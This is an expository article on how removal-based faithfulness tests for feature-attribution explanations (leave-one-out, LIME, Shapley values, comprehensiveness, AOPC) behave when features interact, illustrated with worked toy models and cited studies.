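# Evaluating Explanations That Name Several Features: What Happens When Features Are Removed Together

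## What it means to remove a feature and score an explanation

A machine-learning model turns an input into an output, often a score such as the probability that a film review is positive or that a borrower will repay. The computations inside a large model are not readable, so researchers have built explanation methods that identify the parts of the input on which a single prediction depended. Many of these methods remove part of the input, run the model again, and measure how much the score changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 published methods that work this way, including several of the most widely used. The same procedure can also test explanations. If certain words are the reason for a prediction, deleting them should lower the score.

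Some notation helps. Write f(x) for the score that the model gives to an input x, usually the score of the class it predicts. The input has d features, which may be words, image patches or entries in a loan application. Most models can't run on an input with a hole in it, so removing a feature usually means replacing it with a stand-in value, or baseline, such as a zero, a grey patch or the feature's average over a dataset (the choice can change the result). For any set S of features, the drop is

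D(S) = f(x) − f(x with S removed).

A positive drop means the features in S were raising the score, and a negative drop means they were lowering it. For a single feature i, the drop is D(i).

An input with d features has 2^d possible sets to remove, which is more than a million for 20 features. A table listing the drop for each set would be too long to read, so every explanation of this kind summarises that table, and the methods differ mostly in how they summarise it.

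### Numbers or a list

An attribution gives each feature one number for its importance to the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate the idea with a model that diagnoses a patient with flu. Sneezing and headache count in favour of the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A subset explanation, which language researchers call a rationale, names a set of features without scoring them. For the same patient, it might be "sneezing, headache".

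Ranking the features by their numbers and keeping the top k is an easy way to turn an attribution into a subset explanation. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) did this for a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. It set k separately for each dataset, to the average length of the human-marked evidence. The human annotations therefore determine how many words the explanation includes, but not which words.

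Converting attributions to a list of the top k features loses information. With k = 2, attributions of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48 and attributions of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 both select the first two features, although the cut-off is arbitrary in the first case and natural in the second. Some methods search for a set of features directly instead of computing attributions first. Covert and colleagues describe methods that look for the smallest set that can keep the score above a threshold on its own, and others that look for the best set of a fixed size. With 20 features and a set size of three, there are 1,140 candidates, and the number grows quickly from there, so in practice these methods search for approximate solutions.

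### Three ways to assign the numbers

Leave-one-out scoring is the most direct method. It removes only feature i and uses the drop D(i) as the attribution. This takes only one extra run of the model per feature. In work on images, the same procedure is called occlusion because removing a feature means covering a patch.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, removes many features at a time and fits a simple model to the results. It first represents the input as a string of ones and zeros, where a one means that a word or image patch is present. It then switches off random selections of features, runs the model on each altered input, and gives more weight to those closer to the original. Finally, it fits a linear model to the model's scores, using at most K features, and takes the coefficients as the attributions. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier separated newsgroup posts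 about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if the model is strongly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

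Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP on them. Let v(S) be the model's score when it receives only the features in S, with stand-ins for the rest. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

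where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The right-hand bracket is what i adds when it joins the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. In words: add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average what i contributes on arrival. The values always sum to the drop from removing everything. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive attribution combines this property with two more, namely that an absent feature gets zero, and that a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. The price is that an exact calculation needs all 2^d sets, so working implementations usually sample or exploit the structure of the model.

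LIME, leave-one-out scores and Shapley values are closely related, and differ in which removals they count and how heavily. Covert and colleagues showed that LIME's linear fit, without its limit on the number of features, reproduces leave-one-out scores if only the full input and the inputs missing one feature have any weight. A different weighting reproduces Shapley values.

### A model on which they all agree

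Suppose a review model starts from a score of 0.1, adds 0.5 if a review contains "superb" and adds 0.3 if it contains "funny". The example review contains both words.

| Words the model receives | Score | Drop from the full input |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" and "funny" | 0.9 | 0 |
| "superb" only | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| "funny" only | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Leave-one-out reads its answer straight off the middle rows. Removing "superb" costs 0.5 and removing "funny" costs 0.3.

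For the Shapley values, d = 2, so each word can be added to two sets, the empty set and the set containing only the other word. Each set has a weight of ½.

φ(superb) = ½ (0.6 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.5

φ(funny) = ½ (0.4 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.3

The two brackets in each line are equal because "superb" adds 0.5 whether or not "funny" is there. This is all "additive" means here, and it is why the averaging makes no difference.

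LIME gives the same numbers because a linear model with a constant of 0.1 and coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3 fits all four rows exactly, so the weighting of the rows doesn't affect the result (as long as K allows both words). The pattern holds for linear models of any size. If feature i has coefficient w and is replaced by its average value, its drop and its Shapley value both equal w times the difference between its actual value and that average, provided the features are independent.

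Such agreement is unusual outside toy cases. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. With that much disagreement, a user needs a way to tell which explanation to believe.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

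Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does on a given input, while plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

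So asking people whether an explanation looks right can't test faithfulness. People who already understood the model well enough to answer wouldn't need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people do a task better doesn't test it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the highlights on content words, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its output.

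They also think complete faithfulness is unattainable, since any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so they ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree. Removal tests partly meet this request because they return a number, but they measure only the model's output and use changes in it as a proxy for the reasoning that produced it.

### The single-feature test

The simplest removal test removes one feature at a time. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) gives a standard version, which records how far the probability of the predicted class falls when each feature is removed, then computes the correlation between these drops and the attributions under test. The paper applies the test to LIME, SHAP and its own self-explaining network on several small public datasets. A high correlation means that the features with large attributions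 are the ones whose individual removal lowers the probability most.

Leave-one-out scores pass this test perfectly because they are the drops themselves. The test in effect measures how closely other methods match leave-one-out, so its results will matter little to anyone who thinks leave-one-out is the wrong summary. Doubling every attribution also leaves the correlation unchanged, so a perfect correlation doesn't show that an attribution of 0.5 corresponds to a drop of 0.5.

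In an additive model, though, the single-feature test is as good as any test could be. Each feature contributes a fixed amount whatever else is present, so removing a set takes away exactly the sum of its members' contributions:

D(S) = the sum of D(i) over all i in S.

In the review example, D(superb and funny together) = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which matches the bottom row of the table. If every attribution equals its own feature's drop, then adding up the attributions in any set gives that set's joint drop without running the joint removal. Twenty single removals are enough to calculate the joint drops for all of the million-odd sets. The top k features are also always the k features whose joint removal causes the largest drop.

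*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls the general property Sensitivity-n. An attribution method satisfies it when, for every set of n features, the attributions sum to the change in output from removing those features together. Sensitivity-1 is the single-feature test with equality in place of correlation. The paper proves that the attribution methods it compares satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task at hand. Because exact equality is too strict a requirement, evaluators use correlation here too. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) explains that they remove random sets of n features and correlate the drop in output for each set with its summed attributions.

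### Comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap

A subset explanation has no numbers to correlate with anything, so it needs tests that treat the set as a unit. DeYoung and colleagues proposed a pair that has since become standard. For a set S of named features,

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with S removed) = D(S),

sufficiency gap = f(x) − f(x with only S kept) = D(all features outside S).

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's confidence in its prediction drops a lot when the named features are removed. The sufficiency gap should be low, which means the named features alone are nearly enough to produce the prediction. (The original paper calls this gap "sufficiency", which is confusing because lower values are better.) Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the named features, which is a bad sign for the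 explanation.

If an explanation of the review names only "superb", its comprehensiveness is 0.5, the drop from removing "superb", and its sufficiency gap is 0.3, the drop from removing "funny". The two add up to 0.8, the drop from removing everything. In an additive model they always add up to that total, so reporting both is redundant because either can be computed from the other.

The benchmark also shows that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention weights, which a network uses internally to combine information from different words. Attention agreed better with the words that people had marked, scoring 0.417 on a measure of ranking accuracy against LIME's 0.280. But attention was less faithful when measured by removing the top-ranked words, which lowered the model's score by an average of 0.129 for attention,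 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for random rankings. These averages were taken over cut-offs from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

Real models are not additive. Jacovi and Goldberg list the independence of different parts of the input as an assumption behind word-by-word importance maps and the removal tests applied to them, but they don't endorse it. The assumption matters as soon as an explanation names more than one feature. If a lender's model rejects an applicant and the explanation names income, existing debt and length of credit history, that is a claim about a set of three. There are seven ways to remove some or all of them: three single removals, three pairs and the full triple. The single-feature test covers the three single removals, and comprehensiveness measures only the triple. In an additive model, the drops from single removals would determine the other four results, but in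 real models evaluators have to measure the joint removals directly.

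## Why removing two features differs from adding up two single removals

With a model that isn't additive, two features are enough for single removals to mislead. For features i and j, the pairwise interaction is

I = D(i) + D(j) − D(i and j).

It compares the sum of the two single drops with the drop from removing both features at once, and in an additive model it is zero. Writing each drop as a difference between two scores gives

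I = f(x) − f(x without i) − f(x without j) + f(x without both),

so measuring I takes four runs of the model. It is also the drop from removing i while j is present, minus the further drop from removing i once j has gone. If i matters equally in both situations, I is zero. Otherwise the importance of i depends on j, and no single number for i can be right in both.

### Complementary, redundant and reversing pairs

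Three logical functions show the main ways this can happen. Each takes two features, which have the value 1 when present and 0 when removed. AND outputs 1 only if both features are present, OR outputs 1 if at least one is, and XOR outputs 1 if exactly one is. Both features are present in the input being explained.

| Function | D(1) | D(2) | D(1 and 2) | I | Shapley values | Kind of pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
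| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | ½ and ½ | complementary |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | ½ and ½ | redundant |
| XOR | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 and 0 | reversing |

With AND, removing either feature takes the score from 1 to 0, so removing the other as well changes nothing. The two single drops add up to 2, but the joint drop is only 1. With OR, either feature alone keeps the score at 1, so both single drops are 0 and only removing both features lowers the score. With XOR, the score starts at 0, rises to 1 when either feature is removed, and returns to 0 when both are removed, so the direction of each feature's effect depends on whether the other is present.

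The Shapley column follows a simple rule. With two features, the Shapley value of i works out as

φ(i) = D(i) − I/2,

so the method splits the interaction equally between the two features. For AND this lowers each value from 1 to ½, and for OR it raises each from 0 to ½. The two functions end up with identical Shapley values although one needs both features and the other needs only one.

Reporting I alongside the Shapley values would separate AND from OR, but I can be ambiguous too. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, uses the same quantity, averaged over many stand-in values from the training data instead of a single baseline. Oh points out that an OR with both features at 1 and an AND with one feature at 0 can have the same interaction value. If each stand-in value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the OR has single drops of 0 and 0 and a joint drop of ¼, so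 I = −¼. The AND has single drops of 0 and −½ and a joint drop of −¼, so I is again −¼. The single drops distinguish the OR, where the features substitute for each other, from the AND, where the feature at 0 stops the other from affecting the score and replacing the 0 tends to raise the score.

Oh's method therefore compares a feature's effect on its own with its effect alongside all the others, and assigns a label such as "amplified" (AND-like) or "redundant" (OR-like). On eight real tabular datasets, between 45% and 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. The labels depend on a threshold for the smallest effect worth counting, so some of these pairs may just fall on either side of it. But where Oh knew the true logic, the labels on trained models matched it in 95% of cases. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect on its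 own, plus an interaction component that changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

### "Good" and "nice" in the same review

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, give an example with a model simple enough to read. It scores film reviews with four rules, and the first that applies decides the score:

- If the review contains "very good", return 0.9.
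- Otherwise, if it contains "nice", return 0.7.
- Otherwise, if it contains "good", return 0.6.
- Otherwise, return 0.

The review is "The movie was good, it was actually nice."

| Words removed | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.7 | 0 |
| "nice" | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| "good" | 0.7 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0.7 |

Removing "nice" alone lowers the model's output by 0.1, removing "good" alone leaves it unchanged, and removing both lowers it by 0.7. The interaction is the sum of the single drops minus the joint drop, or 0.1 + 0 − 0.7 = −0.6. Because it is negative, the words are redundant. Subtracting half of the interaction from each single drop gives Shapley values of 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good".

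Removing one word at a time suggests that "good" is irrelevant and that "nice" hardly matters. The single drops account for 0.1 of a score of 0.7. On the single-feature test, leave-one-out gets a perfect correlation, as it always does, and the Shapley values get 0.77 across the eight words of the review. Removing both words together reverses this ranking, because the Shapley values add up to exactly 0.7 and the leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.1.

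Subset explanations have the same problem. Naming only "nice" gives a sufficiency gap of 0, which is ideal, and a comprehensiveness of 0.1, which is poor. Naming both words keeps the gap at 0 and raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, even though the rule for "nice" produced the score and the rule for "good" never ran. Camburu and colleagues think there is a reasonable case for either explanation. Only "nice" mattered for the score of 0.7, but "good" would have kept it at 0.6 if "nice" had been missing.

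They also note that one can't tell from the Shapley values alone whether the model needs both words or whether one is redundant. Suppose a second model returns 0.7 when both words are present, 0.1 for "nice" alone, and 0 for "good" alone or for neither. Its Shapley values are again 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". But removing "nice" now lowers the output by 0.7, removing "good" lowers it by 0.6, and the interaction is +0.6. The same explanation therefore fits both a model in which either word is nearly enough and one in which neither has much effect without the other.

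The same word can also be complementary to one word and redundant with another. Another review in the paper reads "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", and the original four-rule model scores it 0.9. Removing either "very" or "good" lowers the score by 0.2, and removing both also lowers it by 0.2 because the rule for "nice" then sets the score. This pair is complementary, with I = +0.2. Removing "good" and "nice" together lowers the score by the full 0.9, although removing "nice" alone doesn't change it, so that pair is redundant, with I = −0.7. A single label for "good", of the kind Oh's method assigns, has to combine the two relationships.

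### Redundant evidence in real documents

Long documents contain repeated information, so redundancy is easy to find outside toy models. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied questions about long PDFs for which people had marked where the evidence was. The answer to one question was a survey figure of 92%. The marked evidence was a chart on page 7, but the figure also appeared in the text of that page and in a chart and a sentence on page 34. Of the 154 questions in their main sample, 19.5% had at least one such copy outside the marked location.

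They then took questions that a model had answered correctly, masked parts of the document, and asked the questions again. The results below compare questions whose key fact appeared more than once in the document with questions whose key fact appeared only once.

| Model | Questions with copies | Still correct with marked evidence masked | Still correct with every known copy masked | Facts without copies: still correct with evidence masked |
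|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

Removing the marked evidence lowers the first model's average score by 0.14, and removing all the copies lowers it by 0.69, where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct after the smaller removal but became wrong after the larger one. The samples are small, but the gap is large for all four models. Some answers stayed correct even after the larger removal, possibly because of guessing, background knowledge or copies that nobody found.

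Yuan and colleagues distinguish masking one location, which tests whether the model needs that location, from masking every copy of a fact, which tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Evaluators tend to merge the two questions. If the answer doesn't change after masking one location, the model didn't need that location, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model ignored the document. This mistake matters in practice because some systems mask the passage that a model cites and withhold the answer if it doesn't change. Neither test can show which copy the model read.

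### The error that two numbers can't avoid

A better attribution method can't solve the problem, because the difficulty lies in describing three drops with two numbers. Suppose an explanation gives feature i the number a and feature j the number b. There are three removals to predict, and the errors are

- |D(i) − a| when only i goes,
- |D(j) − b| when only j goes,
- |D(i and j) − (a + b)| when both go.

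The interaction can be rewritten in terms of the same three differences, since a and b cancel:

I = [D(i) − a] + [D(j) − b] − [D(i and j) − (a + b)].

By the triangle inequality, the size of a sum is never greater than the sizes of its parts added together. The three errors therefore add up to at least |I|, whatever a and b are, so at least one of them is |I|/3 or more.

An explainer can only choose where to put the error. Here are four attributions for AND, where I = +1.

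| Attribution (a, b) | Error, 1 removed | Error, 2 removed | Error, both removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley (½, ½) | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| All credit to one feature (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal errors (⅔, ⅔) | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 |

All four reach the minimum. Leave-one-out is exact on the single removals, so all of its error falls on the joint one. Shapley is exact on the joint removal and splits the error equally between the single ones. This holds for every two-feature model, because the rule φ(i) = D(i) − I/2 makes each single error |I|/2. Leave-one-out therefore scores better on a test that counts only single removals, and Shapley on one that counts only the joint removal. They tie if all three errors are added with equal weight.

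A well-known method, Integrated Gradients, produces the odd-looking third row. It averages the model's slope along a straight path from the baseline to the input. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3. With zero as the baseline, this model behaves like AND, because removing either feature or both lowers the output by 1. Integrated Gradients gives the whole 1 to the first feature and nothing to the second, while Shapley gives each feature ½. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced Integrated Gradients, calls the choice between the two subjective, and the total error gives no reason to prefer either.

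People's intuitions don't settle the question either. Lundberg and Lee told participants a story about three people who scored 5, 4 and 0 and earned money according to the highest score. The participants divided the 5 into 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. The leave-one-out scores would be 1, 0 and 0. Camburu and colleagues point out that the study gives neither the number of participants nor the instructions they received. Even a large, well-documented study would show only which division people find fair, which is a matter of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

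### From pairs to larger sets

The same reasoning limits Sensitivity-n, which requires attributions to add up to the joint drop for every set of n features. Proposition 4 of *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* states that Sensitivity-n can hold for every n only if the model behaves linearly. One pair with a non-zero interaction I is enough to prove this. Sensitivity-1 forces a = D(i) and b = D(j), so a + b differs from the pair's joint drop by exactly |I| and Sensitivity-2 fails.

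The proposition covers five methods, but the condition for leave-one-out alone is weaker. A model that adds the square of one feature to the square of another isn't linear, but the drops from removing each feature still add up, so leave-one-out satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n. Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature by the model's slope, gives twice the correct drop on the same model. Curved responses to single features therefore make only some of the methods fail Sensitivity-n, while interactions between features make all five fail.

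The paper also reports results from the correlation version of the test on a thousand inputs per dataset, with a hundred random sets of each size up to about 80% of the input. The correlation for leave-one-out fell steadily as the sets grew. Integrated Gradients and related methods did better where many features acted together. In an image of a handwritten zero, removing the pixels that leave-one-out ranked highest lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those ranked highest by Integrated Gradients lowered it more. The paper suggests this happens because many pixels are redundant, so removing one of them hardly changes the score but removing several does.

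A very shallow network was an exception in the same experiments. It behaved almost linearly on film reviews, so all the methods agreed and nearly every set size gave the maximum correlation. A recurrent network, which reads the words in order and multiplies internal signals together, had the same 87.3% accuracy on the same reviews, but even two closely related methods disagreed on it. An evaluator therefore has to check the model itself, because neither the task nor the accuracy shows whether single removals are safe to add up.

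*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no condition with a matter of degree. It covers smooth models and any attribution method with three common properties: the attributions add up to the total drop from input to baseline, a feature that never affects the output gets zero, and the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of those for each model. If the method also responds only gradually to small changes in the model, its attributions must equal slope times distance from the baseline, plus a remainder no larger than L × d × M / 2. Here d is the number of features, L limits how strongly the attributions respond to changes in the model, and M is the model's greatest curvature over the input space. When M is zero, all such methods agree. For a large network, the bound is probably too loose to be very useful, because it grows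 with d and depends on the most curved point, and M also includes curvature unrelated to interactions.

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictions?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested LIME, SHAP and three other explainers on 2,000 generated formulas whose true contributions they could calculate. If a formula contained a joint term for two features, they compared that term with the sum of the explainer's two numbers, so an explainer was not penalized for how it split the credit between them. The errors of all five explainers still grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP was the most accurate. LIME failed to return any explanation for the harder formulas, which is the only reason it seemed to improve on formulas with more features.

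Random formulas may not resemble trained models. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) masked random parts of the inputs to language and image–text models and tried to predict the outputs. An additive fit stopped improving as more masked inputs were supplied, while a fit that included interactions kept improving. The fit with interactions reconstructed the outputs roughly 15% to 25% more faithfully on average. The additive approximation is therefore still useful on these models, but more data won't close the gap.

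### Products of many features

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) examines how large the unavoidable error can get when many features interact. It studies networks that build their output from one contribution per feature, but the same arithmetic applies to attributions. The simplest case is a product of d features that all equal 1, which is AND with d inputs. Removing any one or more of the features lowers the output by exactly 1. The scores in an ideal attribution would therefore have to add up to 1 over every non-empty set of features, which is impossible when d is 2 or more. The total deletion error adds up, over all possible removals, how far the summed scores are from the actual drop in output.

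Finding the attributions that minimise this total is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem. Each linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, and any valid solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the original total. You et al. prove that such bounds hold for every attribution of the product. They prove the same for insertion error, which comes from adding features to an empty input, when the model is a sum of two products that share some of their features.

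The proofs don't say how the floors grow with d. For that, You and colleagues ran a solver for values of d from 2 to 20 and fitted curves to the results. The fitted curve for deletion on a single product is

−1.030 + e^(−1.171 + 0.665d),

which nearly doubles with each extra feature. They present exponential growth as a conjecture in both settings, and the fit is much rougher for the sum of two products.

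For the single product, a short calculation confirms the conjecture. Averaging an attribution over all reorderings of the features can't increase the total error, so giving every feature the same number is as good as anything else. The best choice is then about 2/d each, and the smallest possible total is

C(d, ⌊d/2⌋) − 1,

where C(d, ⌊d/2⌋) is the number of ways to choose half of the d features, rounding down. This equals 1 for two features, the same as the bound from the triangle inequality. It is 251 for 10 features and 184,755 for 20, and the fitted curve gives about 185,000 there.

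These totals grow mostly because there are more sets of features to remove. Averaged over all the non-empty sets, the smallest possible error per removal falls from 0.33 with two features to 0.25 with ten and 0.18 with twenty.

Insertion gives a very different picture of the same product. The score stays at 0 until the last feature arrives, so an attribution of zero for every feature is wrong about only one set, the complete one. You and colleagues prove that the total insertion error needn't exceed 1, however many features there are. A blank explanation therefore does nearly perfectly on insertion. It also does well on the sum of two products. With 18 features in three equal groups, a blank explanation has a total error of 128 over 262,144 possible insertions, since nearly all of them leave the score at 0. Adding up errors over all sets hides the few sets in which the model responds. (An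 explanation that scores whole groups of features can bring both kinds of error to zero on these functions.)

### When every pair looks harmless

Measuring every pairwise interaction still doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will notice a decisive set. Take an OR of three features, all present. Removing any one costs nothing and removing any two costs nothing, so I is zero for each pair. Removing all three costs 1. The third-order interaction picks this up:

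D(1) + D(2) + D(3) − D(1 and 2) − D(1 and 3) − D(2 and 3) + D(1, 2 and 3) = 1.

With 20 features, an evaluator could test all 20 single removals and all 190 pairs and find no effect, even though removing one of the 1,140 possible triples would change the output. The survey figure in the study by Yuan and colleagues appeared in four places. If the model could answer from any one of them, even removing three would not reveal that it relied on the figure.

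This also adds a condition to the proof of Proposition 4. With the three-way OR, no pair interacts while the third feature is present. Removing the third feature first makes the other two an ordinary redundant pair with I = −1. A non-additive model always has an interacting pair, but finding it may require removing other features first.

Complementary triples are easier to detect by removal. In an AND of three features, removing any one feature already lowers the output by 1, and each pair has I = +1. If features are instead added to an empty input, the OR is easier to detect, because its output changes with the first feature, while the AND's output doesn't change until the third. Questions that need several pieces of evidence behave like an AND. In a question-answering example from *SPEX* (2025), the strongest three-way interaction was between the three sentences that people had marked as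 the evidence.

There is some evidence that large interactions in real models tend to come with strong interactions among smaller sets of the same features. Butler and colleagues took 20 samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task and listed the strongest interactions in each. For each interaction, they checked what share of its subsets with one feature fewer were also on the list. The average share was consistently above 80%. Their interactions differ from I because they come from random masks that hide half of the features on average, so the effect of a pair is averaged over cases in which other features are already missing. By that measure, the three-way OR has single, pairwise and three-way effects of equal size and would easily pass the 80% check. An evaluator who removes pairs only from the complete input would still find no effect.

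## How faithfulness scores for sets of features behave

An input with 100 features has 100 single removals, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. If one run of the model takes a tenth of a second, testing every triple for a single input takes about four and a half hours, and testing every set of four takes about four and a half days. Evaluators therefore test a small selection of sets, and faithfulness scores differ mainly in how they choose the sets. Some use only the set the explanation names, some remove features in the order the explanation ranks them, and some draw sets at random. When features interact, results for the selected sets don't reliably predict results for other sets.

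### One named set

Comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap are the scores that require the least computation. Once the evaluator has fixed k, the number of top-ranked features to name, both can be computed from three runs of the model. In an additive model, the two scores are related in a way that makes one of them redundant, but this relation does not hold when features interact.

The second film review from Camburu and colleagues, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", shows how much the two can differ. Their four-rule model gives 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". An explanation could name any of three pairs of words.

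| Words named | Score with only these kept | Sufficiency gap | Score with these removed | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "very", "good" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| "good", "nice" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| "very", "nice" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The pair "very" and "good" has the best sufficiency gap and the worst comprehensiveness. On its own, it triggers the rule that produced the score, but removing it leaves "nice", which keeps the score at 0.7. Removing "good" and "nice" disables all three rules, so that pair has by far the highest comprehensiveness, although keeping only those two words doesn't restore the original 0.9.

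The choice of metric can change which explainer appears more faithful. Leave-one-out gives 0.2 to "very", 0.2 to "good" and 0 to "nice", so its top two words are the first pair. The Shapley values are about 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and 0.12 for "very", so their top two are the second pair. At k = 2, leave-one-out is therefore more faithful by the sufficiency gap, while Shapley is more faithful by comprehensiveness.

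Naming all three words gives a gap of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.9, the best result on both scores. On any input, an explanation that names every feature has a gap of zero and a comprehensiveness equal to the full drop. Neither score includes a penalty for length, so comparing sets of different sizes is unfair unless the evaluator controls for size.

### Removing features in order

The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, avoids having to choose one k. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, define it for an input with N features and a removal order r as

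AOPC = (1/N) × the sum over i from 1 to N of [f(x) − f(x without the first i features in r)].

The evaluator removes the top-ranked feature and records the drop in the score, then removes the second as well and records the total drop, and so on until nothing is left. AOPC is the average of these drops. A high value means the score fell early. DeYoung and colleagues' figures for LIME and attention were averages of this kind, calculated over cut-offs up to half of the words.

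A deletion curve plots the score against the number of features removed. For an insertion curve, the evaluator starts from an empty or blurred input, restores the features from most to least important, and averages the scores along the way. A high average is good here too, because it means a few features were enough to bring the score back.

Three words can be ordered in six ways. The insertion column below averages the scores after one, two and three words have returned.

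| Order, most important first | Drop after 1 | Drop after 2 | Drop after 3 | AOPC | Insertion average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, nice, very | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| nice, good, very | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| very, nice, good | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| very, good, nice | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| good, very, nice | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| nice, very, good | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

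The Shapley order, "good, nice, very", has the highest AOPC. Leave-one-out ranks "nice" last, which gives an AOPC of 0.43 whichever of the other two words comes first. The best order for insertion, "good, very, nice", is close to the worst for deletion. It does well on insertion because "good" scores 0.6 by itself and adding "very" next completes the phrase "very good" as early as possible.

Ties are another problem. Leave-one-out gives "very" and "good" the same number, so the attribution alone doesn't determine which goes first. The insertion average is the best of all six if "good" goes first and the second worst if "very" does.

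The problem grows when the other seven words of the review are included. None of them affects the score, and removing "nice" alone doesn't either, so leave-one-out gives all eight words an attribution of zero. The AOPC over ten words is 0.76 if the tie-break puts "nice" third and 0.27 if it puts "nice" last, even though the attribution is identical. Redundant features are especially prone to this problem because removing one alone often leaves the score unchanged, as removing an irrelevant feature does.

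### Comparing AOPC between models

AOPC also depends on the model, even when the explanation is as good as it can be. Edin and colleagues show this with two small models on four features, all present:

- OR model: 0.7 × (x1 OR x2) + 0.3 × (x3 OR x4)
- AND model: 0.7 × (x1 AND x2) + 0.3 × (x3 AND x4)

Both models start from a score of 1. In the OR model, the best order removes x1 and x2, then x3 and x4. The total drop after each removal is 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, for an AOPC of 0.6. In the AND model, the best order gives a total drop of 0.7 after one removal and 1 after two, for an AOPC of 0.925. The worst order gives an AOPC of 0.325 in the OR model and 0.65 in the AND model. The worst ranking of features in the AND model therefore scores higher than the best ranking in the OR model.

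The best possible AOPC can differ between models even when their features don't interact. Two linear models with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 have exactly correct attributions, but their best AOPCs are 0.75 and 0.90. The second model has most of its weight on one feature, so its output falls faster as features are removed.

Edin and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each score between its limits:

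normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC).

On the film review with three words, the limits are 0.40 and 0.67. The Shapley order therefore gets 1 and leave-one-out gets 0.125.

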